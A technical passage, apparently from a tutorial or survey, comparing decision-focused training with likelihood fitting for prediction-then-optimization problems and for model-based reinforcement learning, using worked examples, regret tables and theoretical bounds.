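P_H(ĉ − c), where P_H = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹Jᵀ(JH⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹JH⁻¹.

H describes the curvature of the known part of the objective, and J contains the constraints that currently limit the decision. P_H removes the part of the error that could change the decision only by violating these constraints, and rescales the rest. Lee and colleagues' method, PEAR, requires solving the optimization problem once and then solving a small system of linear equations.

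In the two-route example the shares must add up to 1, so P_H subtracts the average error from each error and divides by λ. The prediction of 1.05 has errors of 0 and 0.15. With λ at 0.1, PEAR turns these into −0.75 and 0.75, so gradient descent lowers the prediction for the second route relative to the first. If both predictions were too high by 0.15, both values would be zero, because adding the same amount to both costs doesn't change which route is cheaper.

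The table shows how each loss responds to a small increase in the predicted cost of the second route, whose actual cost is 0.9. A positive number means gradient descent will lower the prediction. The two penalized methods differ at 1.05 because PEAR counts the penalty as part of the cost.

| Method | Prediction of 0.2 | Prediction of 1.05 | Prediction of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −1.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
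| Decision loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SPO+ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Differentiating the penalized solver | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Random noise | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| PEAR | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Only squared error has a gradient that would correct the harmless prediction of 0.2. At a prediction of 2, which leads to the wrong route, squared error still provides a gradient and SPO+ does too, but the other losses do not.

The result for PEAR requires a strictly curved objective and constraints that don't switch on or off when the prediction changes slightly. For linear problems, Lee and colleagues add the same kind of penalty as above, but acknowledge that the gradient can still be weak over large regions. They therefore add back some of the error that the projection removed. Because they scale this part to the size of the projected error, it wouldn't help with the prediction of 2, where the projected error is zero.

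### Fitting the stock-ordering model by cost

Training on cost is easier when the decision can take any value in a range, as with an order quantity. In the earlier example, demand was exponential, the model was normal and the shortage cost was 99. Fitting by likelihood led the retailer to order 3.33 units instead of 4.61.

Under a normal model with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best order is μ + 2.33σ. At an order of 3.33, each extra unit saves 99 in the 3.6% of periods when demand exceeds the order and costs 1 in the rest. Ordering slightly more therefore lowers the average cost at a rate of 2.59 per unit. Since the order rises by 2.33 for each unit increase in σ, the gradient of the average cost with respect to σ is about −6.

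If the retailer keeps the mean at 1, training raises the standard deviation until demand exceeds the order in 1% of periods, which happens at about 1.55. The order is then 4.61, and its expected cost is 4.61 instead of 5.92. The model is still normal, and it fits the data worse than before by about 0.15 nats per observation.

Cost alone doesn't determine both parameters. A mean of 1.29 and a standard deviation of about 1.43 lead to the same order and reduce the fit by only 0.12 nats. A mean of 4.14 and a standard deviation of 0.2 also lead to the same order, but this model predicts that demand will nearly always exceed 3.5, which happens in only 3% of periods. If shortages and surpluses both began to cost 1 per unit, the expected cost would be 0.74 with the mean at 1, close to the lowest possible, but 3.17 with the mean at 4.14. It is therefore sensible to fix some parameters or penalize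 a loss of fit during training.

Training on cost also depends heavily on a few records. With 50 past periods, the order quantity that would have cost the least over those periods equals the highest demand on record. The true expected cost of that order is 5.46 on average, so the retailer gets only about a third of the improvement available with unlimited data.

### Results when the model is misspecified

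A 2024 survey by Mandi and co-authors grouped the field's methods into those that smooth the optimization problem, those that use a substitute loss and those that add noise. Later papers have reused its test problems, which include energy scheduling and knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a limit).

Lee and colleagues tested PEAR on finding the lowest-cost path through a grid with 40 edges. The edge costs are a polynomial function of the features, but the model is linear, so it becomes more misspecified as the polynomial's degree rises. Each method trained on 1,000 cases. The table gives the normalized regret, averaged over five runs.

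| Training method | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.14% | 2.0% | 6.6% | 15.4% |
| SPO+ | 0.12% | 0.76% | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| Random noise | 0.18% | 0.95% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| PEAR | 0.10% | 0.77% | 2.1% | 4.2% |

At degree 2, the choice of method makes almost no difference. At degree 8, training on decisions reduces regret by about two thirds or more, and the three decision-focused methods differ by less than the variation between runs. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the costs at degree 8 by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, regret rose to 20.7% with squared error and to about 10.4% with each decision-focused method.

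The gains can be much larger in problems with more possible decisions. Zheng, de Nijs and Lam (2026), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection*, used a linear model to plan tours that visit every point on a map once. With costs of degree 4, tours based on squared-error training cost on average 33% more than the best possible tour for 50 points and 98% more for 200 points. Tours based on their decision-focused method, DFLNOL, cost 12% and 14% more. With 200 points and degree 6, the excess was 178% for squared-error training and 21% for DFLNOL. One likely reason is that a larger map has many more connections, and the solver picks those whose costs the model underestimates most. These results come from synthetic data and a single random starting point for the models.

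The evidence from real data is weaker. Lee and colleagues built portfolios from the stocks in the S&P 100 index. PEAR had a normalized regret of 85.4%, compared with 90.8% for squared error, but this 5.4-point gap is smaller than the standard deviation of PEAR's results across five runs, which was 6.9 points. With regrets this high, neither model came close to the best portfolio in hindsight.

### Small datasets

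Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, used only 102 days of data to study how the ride-hailing company DiDi could divide a subsidy budget between 105 cities. The company's existing model, a collection of decision trees trained on squared error, had a normalized regret of 2.54%. A neural network trained with SPO+ had a regret of 2.40%, but its squared prediction error was 2.04, compared with 0.45 for the trees. The true response rates to the subsidies clustered around two values, while the network's predictions clustered around one. This matters to a company that also uses the predictions to understand its market.

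Yang and colleagues' own method keeps the existing model and multiplies each of its predictions by a factor close to 1. A small network learns the factors by minimizing SPO+, and no prediction can change by more than a chosen percentage. The method had a regret of 2.39% and a prediction error of 0.49. The improvement in regret is small, and the published averages don't show how much the results varied between runs. The method improved DiDi's market simulator more, lowering regret from 2.79% to 2.11%. It works with simulators and decision trees because it doesn't need their gradients.

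On synthetic data, training on decisions sometimes increased regret. In two portfolio problems, a neural network trained with SPO+ had regret of 14.7% and 23.6%, compared with 14.5% and 22.0% when trained on squared error. Choosing a better type of model often mattered more than changing the loss. In one network-flow problem, both neural networks had regret of about 9.4%, while boosted decision trees trained on squared error had 5.8%.

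### Changing conditions

Capitaine and colleagues study sequential decisions in which the relationship between features and costs keeps changing. One of their methods refits the model to all past rounds, and the other updates it using only the latest round. Both smooth the decision during training. In a 5,000-round experiment, they used a linear model to pick the lowest-cost item from several whose costs were highly nonlinear in the features. Both methods led to lower average costs but larger prediction errors than squared-error training or an online version of SPO+.

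Capitaine and colleagues also prove bounds on the average excess cost. For the method that uses all past rounds, the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the analyst can nearly minimize a loss with many local minima, and gradient descent isn't guaranteed to do this.

The optimization problem can also change. Lee and colleagues trained models on paths across the grid in one direction, then swapped the start and the destination. Squared-error training held up best, probably because those models had learned the cost of every edge, including edges that good paths rarely used. In a knapsack problem with a tighter limit, the decision-focused methods held up better. An analyst who expects new constraints should test the model under them before relying on it.

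### Rare large regrets

Training on the average decision loss can produce a model that usually does well but occasionally does very badly. Mandi and colleagues tested this on a grid where some edges cost a tenth of the usual amount 80% of the time and three times the usual amount otherwise, and on a knapsack problem with similar changes. The table shows the average regret in the worst 10% of cases, in each problem's units.

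| Problem | Squared error | SPO+ | SPO+ with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest path, ordinary costs | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Cheapest path, rare high costs | 5.36 | 11.04 | 4.99 |
| Knapsack, ordinary values | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Knapsack, rare low values | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.18 |

Mandi and colleagues say SPO+ did poorly because it gives every case equal weight, but squared error does that too. A more likely explanation is the problem in the two-route example, where SPO+ favoured the route that was cheaper on most days.

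Their remedy, RESTRO, gives more weight during training to cases with a high loss. If ℓ is the SPO+ loss of a case and η is the 90th percentile of the losses in the current batch, the weight is

1/(1 + exp(−β(ℓ/η − 1))).

When β is 10, a case 20% above the percentile gets a weight of 0.88, and a case 20% below it gets 0.12. On the path problem, the advantage over squared error is no larger than the variation between runs, and training with squared error was about five times as fast.

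Reducing the largest regrets can make the worst outcomes worse. In one of Mandi and colleagues' examples, one route always takes 30 minutes, and the other takes 40 minutes on 90% of days and 5 minutes on the rest. In its worst 10% of cases, the first route has a regret of 25 minutes, because the driver misses the rare fast days, compared with 10 minutes for the second. Minimizing these regrets therefore means choosing the second route, even though it takes 36.5 minutes on average and is slower on 90% of days, whereas an ambulance service would presumably prefer the first.

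### What the analyst needs

The analyst needs to know the cost function and the constraints before training. The stock-ordering model depends on the ratio of 99 to 1, so a retailer who is unsure about the cost of a shortage can't avoid that uncertainty by training on cost. If the constraints are also uncertain, the analyst has to specify what happens when a plan turns out to violate one, such as when a route exceeds its time limit.

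Training also requires solving the optimization problem many times. For tours of 200 points, Zheng and colleagues needed about 13 hours to train with SPO+ and Gurobi, a commercial solver. Replacing the solver with a neural network trained to construct tours reduced this to 8 minutes, but regret rose from 25.7% to 35.2%. DFLNOL, which passes gradients directly through such a network, trained in under two minutes. Reusing earlier solutions also saves time. On an energy-scheduling problem, it cut Mandi and colleagues' training time with SPO+ from 1,103 seconds to 98, with nearly the same regret in the worst cases.

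The data is often the hardest requirement to meet. To calculate the cost of a different decision, the analyst must know what would have happened if the decision-maker had taken it. Capitaine and colleagues assume that the costs of all options become known after each round, and Zheng and colleagues train on complete records of past costs. This is reasonable for electricity or share prices, which anyone can look up afterwards, but less so for a driver who records only the time of the route taken.

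### When the data omit the actions not taken

Suppose the driver's model predicts 1.05 for the second route, so the driver takes the first and never learns that the second costs 0.9. If the analyst substitutes the model's prediction for the missing cost, the first route appears best. The calculated decision loss is then zero, so training stops even though the true regret is 0.1.

Using only the days when the driver took the second route can also mislead. Suppose that route costs 0.7 in dry weather and 1.4 in wet weather, and the driver takes it only when it's dry. A model without the weather as a feature would learn a cost of 0.7 and recommend the route every day. If half of all days are wet, taking it every day costs 1.05 on average, more than always taking the first route.

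The driver can solve this by sometimes choosing at random. If the driver takes the second route on a random 10% of days, the analyst can count each of those days ten times and get an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of what any rule for choosing routes would have cost. SPO+ and PEAR can't use such data directly, because they need the costs of both routes on the same day. Squared error can skip the missing costs, which is a practical reason to prefer it when records are incomplete.

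The retailer has a similar problem if it records sales instead of demand. If it orders 3.33 units every period, its recorded sales never exceed 3.33, and they equal 3.33 in the 3.6% of periods when stock runs out. Training on these records selects 3.33 as the cheapest order. The average cost of that order appears to be 2.36 because the records show no shortages, but the true average is 5.92. If the retailer regularly ordered any other amount below 4.61, that amount would seem optimal for the same reason.

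A likelihood can handle these records by treating a sold-out period as demand of at least 3.33, but the estimate of how far demand goes above that level then depends on the assumed normal shape. The earlier check, counting how often demand exceeds the order, still works because the retailer knows when it sold out, even if it doesn't know how many sales it missed. The retailer can raise the order in small steps until stock runs out in only 1% of periods, although measuring a rate that low takes several hundred periods at each step.

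## Choosing between likelihood and decision-focused training

In the route-planning experiments, decision-focused training helped a lot when the linear model was badly wrong but only a little when it was nearly right. Statistical theory explains this pattern and also shows when fitting by likelihood gives better decisions.

### When the model class is correct

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of using the same data. Fit-then-optimize fits the model by maximum likelihood, then optimizes over it. Decision-focused fitting picks the parameters whose decisions would have cost the least on past data. Sample average approximation uses no model and picks the decision with the lowest average cost on past data.

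If the model class contains the true distribution, the regret of all three methods shrinks to zero in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. With enough data, likelihood is the best of the three and sample average approximation the worst. For any level of regret, likelihood then has the lowest chance of exceeding it and sample average approximation the highest, though methods can tie.

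The stock-ordering example shows how large the difference can be. Demand is exponential with mean 1, a shortage costs 99 per unit and a surplus costs 1, so the best order is 4.61. Suppose the retailer now uses the correct class, exponential distributions with an unknown mean. With maximum likelihood, the retailer orders 4.61 times the average of past demand. Decision-focused fitting chooses the mean whose order would have cost the least on past demand, so the retailer orders the 99th percentile of that demand.

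In large samples, the average regret is about 10.6/n with likelihood and 49.5/n with decision-focused fitting. With 1,000 records, the chance of a regret above 0.1 is about 0.2% with likelihood and 16% with decision-focused fitting. Likelihood does better because it uses every record to estimate the mean, while decision-focused fitting estimates the 99th percentile, which depends mainly on the few highest records. More generally, when the model is correct, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples than maximum likelihood (the Cramér-Rao bound). Regret near the best decision is roughly quadratic in the estimation error, so a smaller variance means a smaller average regret.

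The retailer has one parameter and one decision, so decision-focused fitting and sample average approximation lead to the same order. The two methods differ when a few parameters determine many decisions, because the model then shares information between the decisions.

### When the model class is wrong

Under misspecification the order reverses. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the regret of sample average approximation still goes to zero, while the regret of the other two methods may not. The regret that remains is at least as large for likelihood as for decision-focused fitting.

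One of their experiments has several products, with demand for product j normally distributed with mean 3j and standard deviation 1. A shortage costs 5 per unit and a surplus costs 1. The model correctly assumes a mean of jθ, with θ unknown, but the misspecified version assumes the wrong standard deviations. The table applies the large-sample formulas to this set-up with 100 records and five products, with assumed standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The lowest possible expected cost is 7.5.

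| Method | Average regret, correct model | Average regret, wrong standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.0075 | 7.6 |
| Decision-focused fitting | 0.017 | 6.8 |
| Sample average approximation | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Likelihood training estimates θ correctly, at 3, but the assumed standard deviations are too large, so the retailer orders too much of the first four products. Decision-focused training lowers θ to about 2.85. This reduces the surplus, but the retailer then orders too little of the fifth product. Changing θ alone can't correct four wrong standard deviations, so most of the regret remains.

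In another of their experiments, decision-focused fitting can remove all of the permanent regret even though the model is much further from the truth. Demand is normal, with a mean that depends linearly on two features, but the model assumes that demand is uniform between zero and a linear function of the features. The best order is also a linear function of the features, so the uniform model can produce it with a suitable upper limit. Likelihood has no good solution here because normal demand has no upper limit, so every uniform distribution gives zero probability to some possible demands and has an infinite KL divergence from the truth. As more records arrive, maximum likelihood has to keep raising the upper limit to cover the highest demand recorded.

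Sample average approximation doesn't work directly when decisions depend on features. If every past case has different features, a rule that assigns each case its best decision in hindsight has the lowest possible loss on past data but doesn't determine what to do in new cases. The analyst then has to restrict which rules are allowed, and using a model is one way to do that.

### The gap δ and the speed of learning

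In the 2023 comparison, even a tiny misspecification reverses the ranking of the methods as the amount of data goes to infinity. Every real model is at least slightly wrong, so an analyst needs to know how much misspecification matters with a given amount of data. Elmachtoub and colleagues answered this in 2025 by dividing regret into terms that shrink at different rates.

Write v(w) for the true expected cost of decision w, and w_θ for the decision that is best under the model with parameter θ. Let θ_KL be the parameter of the KL-closest model and θ* the parameter that leads to the lowest true expected cost. The gap δ, which measures misspecification in units of cost, is then

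δ = v(w_θ_KL) − v(w_θ*).

Let κ be the regret of w_θ*, the best decision that any model in the class leads to. For large n,

regret with likelihood ≈ κ + δ + A/√n + B_L/n,

regret with decision-focused fitting ≈ κ + B_D/n.

A, B_L and B_D are random because they depend on which records the analyst happened to collect.

- **The permanent terms** don't shrink with more data. Since δ is never negative, likelihood can't do better here.
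- **The 1/√n term** comes from the slope of the expected cost. At θ* the slope is zero, so a small error in the parameter has only a second-order effect. At θ_KL the slope is usually not zero, so small errors raise or lower the cost directly. A averages zero, so this term makes the regret more variable without changing its average.
- **The 1/n term** can favour either method when the model is wrong. It favours likelihood when the model is correct or nearly correct, for the same reason as before: likelihood makes better use of the data.

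If the retailer fits a normal distribution to the exponential demand by likelihood, κ is zero, because some normal distributions lead to the right order, and δ is 1.31. With 1,000 records, the 1/√n term has a standard deviation of about 0.33 and the 1/n term averages about 0.03. The regret from decision-focused fitting averages about 0.05. The 1/n term is slightly smaller with likelihood even here, but the difference of about 0.02 is tiny compared with δ.

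The balance changes if the model is almost right. Suppose demand is close enough to exponential that an exponential model has a δ of 0.05, with 1/n terms of about 10.6/n and 49.5/n as before. Decision-focused fitting reduces average regret by 0.05 but adds about 39/n in sampling error, so likelihood has the lower average regret unless there are more than about 780 records.

Besides average regret, Elmachtoub and colleagues compare the chance that each method's regret exceeds some level t. For t between κ and κ + δ, with enough data, regret almost always exceeds t under likelihood training and almost never does under decision-focused training. If the model is only slightly wrong, likelihood training is less prone to regrets far above κ + δ, apart from an error that vanishes as n grows. For t above κ + δ but not far above it, neither method is always better. A decision-maker who mainly fears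 rare, very large regrets therefore has some reason to prefer likelihood training when δ is small.

These results apply most clearly to small models. The proofs assume that θ_KL and θ* are each unique and that expected costs vary smoothly with the parameters. In the 2023 analysis without features, the conditions for a correct model class imply that there are no more parameters than decisions. The 2025 bounds include an error in the probabilities of order q^(9/4)/√n for a model with q parameters and n records. With 10 parameters, that expression is below 1 only when there are more than about 32,000 records, and the bound also multiplies it by an unknown constant. For a large neural network, the theory can indicate what might happen, but it can't replace a test on held-out data.

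### Linear problems

When total cost is a sum of predicted costs, as in route planning, likelihood can have a larger advantage under a correct model. Hu, Kallus and Mao prove in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (2020) that regret can shrink much faster with fit-then-optimize than with decision-focused fitting if the model class is correct and near-ties between decisions are not too common.

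A version of the two-route example shows why. The first route always costs 1. The second costs x on average, where x is known and varies from day to day, uniformly between 0 and 2. Its actual cost varies around x with a standard deviation of 1. The model predicts x + b, where b is unknown and has a true value of zero. If the driver's estimate of b is off by s, the driver takes the wrong route on a share s/2 of days and loses an average of s/2 on those days, so the average regret over all days is s²/4.

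Least squares, which is the same as maximum likelihood if the variation is normally distributed, estimates b by averaging the prediction errors on all days. With 1,000 days of data, s² averages 0.001 and regret averages 0.00025.

Decision-focused fitting picks the b that would have led to the lowest total cost. Two values of b that differ by s lead to different routes only on days when x falls between their switching points, so the other days provide no information about which is better. The true difference in average cost is about s²/4, while the random variation in the measured difference is about √(s/2n). The method can't reliably detect an error until the true difference exceeds the random variation, which happens when s is of order n^(−1/3). The regret is then of order n^(−2/3), compared with 1/n for least squares. With 1,000 days it averages about 0.0026, ten times the regret of least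 squares, and with a million days the ratio is about 100.

This doesn't contradict the 1/n rate for decision-focused fitting in the previous section, which relies on smoothness conditions that exclude jumps in cost. A small change in an order quantity changes the cost of every period slightly, but a small change in a switching point causes a large jump in the cost of a few days.

Liu describes the problem as a loss of information, since turning predictions into decisions, and decisions into costs, discards much of what the data contain. This helps when the model is wrong, because it removes errors that don't affect the decision, but it makes the estimates less accurate when the model is right.

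### When the decision changes

A planner can use a fitted demand distribution to choose an order quantity for any shortage cost, but a model trained for one shortage cost may have become more accurate for that cost by becoming less accurate for others.

For example, the retailer's normal model, with its mean fixed at 1, has a standard deviation of 1.55 after training on a shortage cost of 99, and it gives the best order for that cost. If the shortage cost then falls to 9, the best order is 2.30, but the trained model gives 2.99. The table shows the regret of both models.

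| Shortage cost | Normal model fitted by likelihood | Normal model trained at a shortage cost of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.31 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.0002 | 0.19 |

Likelihood training does well at a shortage cost of 9 partly because the 90th percentiles of the two distributions happen to be close. When the model is wrong, likelihood training doesn't guarantee good decisions at every shortage cost.

Lee and colleagues also got mixed results on changed problems. Squared-error training did better on the reversed routes, while decision-focused training did better under the tighter knapsack limit.

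A forecasting model trained by likelihood is also easier to share and check within an organization. A retailer can use the same forecast for ordering, staffing and transport, and can compare it with actual sales without knowing how each department uses it. A decision-focused model is harder to check. If it forecasts too much demand, the excess may be a mistake, or it may compensate for the wrong shape of distribution. A manager who lowers the forecast to match sales could therefore make the orders worse.

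### Predictions that work for a family of decisions

A third approach is to make a single predictor reliable for many decisions without requiring it to describe the whole distribution correctly. Zhao and co-authors proposed one version in 2021, called decision calibration. Let c(a, y) be the cost of action a when the outcome is y, and let ŷ be an outcome drawn from the model's prediction for a case x. A predictor is decision-calibrated for a family of costs if

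E[c(a(x), y)] = E[c(a(x), ŷ)]

for every cost in the family and every rule a(x) that would be optimal for some cost in the family if the predictions were correct. In other words, the model correctly predicts the average cost of acting on its own predictions. The retailer's normal model fails this test, since it predicts a cost of 2.67 for the order it recommends and the true cost is 5.92.

The condition guarantees that a decision-maker can't gain by responding to the predictions as if the costs were different. Let a be the rule that is optimal for the decision-maker's costs according to the predictions, and let b be the rule for some other costs in the family. Then

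actual cost of a = predicted cost of a ≤ predicted cost of b = actual cost of b.

The condition is easy to check for a binary event and a choice between two actions. For each probability threshold, the analyst compares the average prediction with the frequency of the event, first among cases with predictions above the threshold and then among those below it. In the insurance example, among buildings whose owners would buy insurance at a given price, the average predicted probability of fire should equal the share that burn.

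Decision calibration doesn't require the predictions to be informative. If one building in 1,000 burns each year, a model that gives every building a probability of 0.001 is decision-calibrated, but it can't identify the wooden buildings that most need insurance.

Omniprediction, introduced by Gopalan and co-authors, addresses this by comparing the predictor with a class of rules that use the features directly, such as "insure every wooden building". For each cost in the family, acting on an omnipredictor must be nearly as good as following the rule in the class that is best for that cost. A model meets this requirement if it correctly predicts the average cost of its own recommendations and of every rule in the class. The argument is the same as above, with b now standing for any of those rules.

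The strength of the guarantee depends on the comparison class. If no rule in the class uses the building material, an omnipredictor can leave it out too. Allowing more possible costs and actions also adds conditions to check, which makes route planning difficult because even a small map has a huge number of routes.

Both guarantees concern averages over the distribution that produced the calibration data. They apply to an insurer that uses a rule on every building, but not necessarily to one that searches thousands of buildings for the most profitable contract. They also no longer hold if the decisions change which cases occur, as when a retailer moves to a price that isn't in its records.

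### Estimating the gap from held-out data

The analyst can estimate δ without knowing the true distribution, provided the records show what each decision would have cost:

1. Fit one model by likelihood and another by the cost of its decisions, using the same model class and training data.
2. Apply both models to held-out cases and record the difference in cost on each case.
3. Calculate the average difference and its standard error.
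4. Repeat the comparison with half of the training data.

The fourth step is useful because the difference in step 3 includes sampling error as well as δ. If D(n) is the average difference with n training records, the expansion above implies that D(n) is about δ − K/n for some constant K. Then 2·D(n) − D(n/2) estimates δ, but the estimate is noisy, so the analyst should average it over several random splits. D(n) is more relevant for choosing a model to use immediately, while the estimate of δ shows whether that choice is likely to change as more data arrive.

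The test needs enough costly cases. For the retailer, the true difference between ordering 3.33 and ordering 4.61 is 1.31 per period, but the difference in a single period has a standard deviation of about 16 because rare shortages are expensive. With 100 held-out periods, the standard error is 1.6, which is larger than the difference. The difference reaches two standard errors at about 600 periods.

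Both models can be poor even when δ is small. In the five-product example, δ is only about 0.8, but both methods lead to roughly twice the lowest possible cost. The analyst should therefore also compare the two models with a more flexible model or, when there are no features, with sample average approximation. If the alternative's decisions cost much less on held-out data, changing the model class will help more than changing the training method.

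If the difference is clearly positive and the decision will stay the same, decision-focused training is better. If it is small compared with its standard error, likelihood is usually preferable, especially with little data or several uses for the model. When the costs may change, the analyst can recalculate both models' held-out costs at each plausible set of prices and weight the results by how often those prices are likely to apply. For the retailer, the model trained at a shortage cost of 99 has the lower average regret unless the shortage cost is 9 for more than about 87% of the time. The retailer could also keep the old records and retrain whenever the shortage cost changes, which would give the right order at both costs.

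## Fitting a model for planning over many steps

In a plan with many steps, the model's prediction for one step becomes the input for the next, so small errors can add up. This matters most in model-based reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns a model of its environment from experience and uses it to choose the actions with the highest predicted reward. Most such agents fit the model by likelihood to predict just the next state, such as a robot's position and speed a moment later, from the current state and action.

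### How one-step errors accumulate

The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is below 1. If every reward lies between 0 and R_max, no value can exceed R_max/(1−γ).

Let TV be the largest total variation distance between the model's prediction for one step and the truth, over all states and actions. An error at one step changes the expected value of the next state by at most TV·R_max/(1−γ). Adding up the discounted errors from every step gives

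value error ≤ γ·R_max·TV/(1−γ)².

With γ at 0.99 and TV at 0.01, the bound is 99 R_max, while the largest possible value is 100 R_max. So a model that is almost exactly right at every step may be almost useless for estimating a policy's value. The bound guarantees an error below 1% of the largest value only if TV is below about 0.0001. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence below 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats at every step would be enough.

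The bound is pessimistic, but errors of this kind can be large. Suppose a walking robot earns R_max at every step until it falls, and nothing afterwards. It has a 1% chance of falling at each step, but its model predicts that it never falls. The value of walking is 100 R_max under the model, but its true value is about 50 R_max. If the chance of falling is instead 0.1% per step, the error is 9.0 R_max and the bound is 9.9 R_max.

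Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of the bound that uses the model's average KL divergence on the data instead of its largest error. This is closer to what likelihood training minimizes, but the bound then needs a second term for how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data. For rewards between −R_max and R_max, this term is

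2√2·γ·R_max·√ε/(1−γ)²,

where ε is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. Suppose the old policy turned left 43% of the time at some junction and the new one turns left half the time. That is a divergence of about 0.01 nats, and with γ at 0.99 the term comes to 2,800 R_max, 14 times the largest error possible. Wei and colleagues also point out that keeping the policies close defeats the purpose, since the agent is usually trying to improve on the old policy quickly.

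Errors also tend to grow because a wrong prediction can take the model into states its training data did not cover, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues note in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may end up in the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. Conversely, an agent with a poor model may act in ways that never expose the model's errors.

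One remedy is to plan less far ahead. With γ at 0.9 and TV still at 0.01, the bound falls to 0.9 R_max, compared with a maximum possible value of 10 R_max. But a reward 50 steps away then counts for only 0.5% of its full value, so a lower γ doesn't suit tasks where the reward comes late. Other remedies are to train the model on multi-step predictions, or to measure its uncertainty and avoid plans that depend on uncertain predictions.

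### Testing whether likelihood predicts reward

Researchers had already noted that the most accurate model need not lead to the best policy. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) were the first to test this systematically, and their paper, *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its usual name, objective mismatch. They used PETS, an existing method that fits neural networks by likelihood and uses them to search for good action sequences. In simulation, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart (cartpole) and make a two-legged robot run (half-cheetah).

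They collected 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models, and measured the average reward PETS earned with each over ten trials. They also measured each model's likelihood on three kinds of data: expert runs with very high rewards, runs by PETS, and states and actions spread across the whole range. The table shows the correlation between likelihood and reward.

| Data used to measure likelihood | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
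|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs by PETS | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole range of states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even at the highest correlation, 0.59, likelihood accounts for only about a third of the variation in reward. Across the whole range of cartpole states, likelihood is no use for predicting reward, probably because most of those states never occur while the agent is balancing the pole. The correlation for half-cheetah on expert runs is low because the rewards fell into two groups, which Lambert and colleagues connect to early trials in which the robot failed and couldn't recover.

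These correlations partly reflect where the models were tested. Lambert and colleagues got a slightly higher correlation on cartpole when they measured likelihood on batches of consecutive steps instead of randomly mixed ones. Cartpole also has a maximum reward of about 180, so more accuracy can't help once a model is good enough to reach it. In one experiment, the reward reached this maximum well before the model's likelihood stopped improving. In another, with 50 trained models of each type, the reward eventually fell while the likelihood on held-out data was still slowly rising. Anyone using held-out likelihood to decide when to stop training would therefore have stopped too late.

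Lambert and colleagues then looked for a model with a high likelihood and a low reward. They started with a cartpole model with a reward of 176 and changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They used CMA-ES to lower the reward, with a large penalty if the held-out likelihood fell. The reward dropped to 98, measured over five trials, and the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that a high held-out likelihood can't rule out a model with a low reward, even on a simple task and with data from the agent's own runs. It doesn't estimate how often such models occur, because ordinary training doesn't search for them.

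One proposed remedy was to give more weight to training examples near the best course of action, with each weight proportional to e^(−d), where d is the example's distance from an expert run. On cartpole, this raised the reward when the training set was small, but with larger sets the results became more variable. Training only on examples very close to the expert run made the agent worse, because it could no longer recover from small deviations.

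The larger problem is that the method needs an expert run, and an agent that already has one has less need for a model. Weighting by density ratios, discussed earlier, doesn't need an expert run because it uses the optimizer's current choices. Lambert and colleagues also consider weighting each state by its reward, but warn that this could make the model accurate near the goal and inaccurate on the way there.

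### Predicting values instead of states

Another approach is to change what the model has to get right. To calculate the value of a state s, the agent adds the immediate reward to the discounted expected value of the next state s′:

V(s) = r(s) + γ·E[V(s′)].

The model of how states change enters this calculation only through E[V(s′)]. Farahmand and co-authors therefore proposed value-aware model learning in 2017. It fits the model by minimizing

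(E_model[V(s′)] − E_true[V(s′)])²

and ignores errors that leave the expected value unchanged. It is a many-step relative of decision-focused learning, with the value function taking the place of the cost of a decision.

The original version fits the model for the worst case over a chosen set of value functions. Farahmand's later version, IterVAML (2018), uses the agent's current estimate of the value function and refits the model as that estimate changes.

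A made-up example shows why the choice of value function matters. A machine has two identical parts. It is good if both work, worn if one has failed, and broken if both have. The owner's model assumes the parts fail independently, each with probability q per month. In fact, a power surge has a 50% chance of destroying both parts each month, and otherwise neither fails.

A good machine is worth 10 and a broken one 0. A worn machine is worth 5 if the owner runs machines until they break, and 8 if the owner repairs worn ones. The table shows the true probabilities for a good machine after one month, the model fitted by likelihood (q = 0.5), and the model fitted to the values with repairs (q ≈ 0.64).

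| | Truth | Likelihood | Value-aware, with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| Worn | 0% | 50% | 46% |
| Broken | 50% | 25% | 41% |
| Expected value without repairs | 5 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Expected value with repairs | 5 | 6.5 | 5 |

Without repairs, the likelihood model and the truth give the same expected value, although their probabilities differ for every condition of the machine. If the owner repairs worn machines, the likelihood model overestimates the expected value by 1.5, because it assigns positive probability to worn machines, which never occur. If a buyer then offers 6 for next month's machine, an owner using the likelihood model keeps a machine worth 5, for a regret of 1. The value-aware model leads to the correct decision, which is to sell, even though its KL divergence from the truth is about 0.08 nats larger.

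The value-aware model fails if the owner stops repairing machines. It then predicts an expected value of 3.6, so the owner would accept an offer of 4 for a machine worth 5. An agent's value function changes whenever its policy improves, so IterVAML keeps refitting the model.

### Value equivalence

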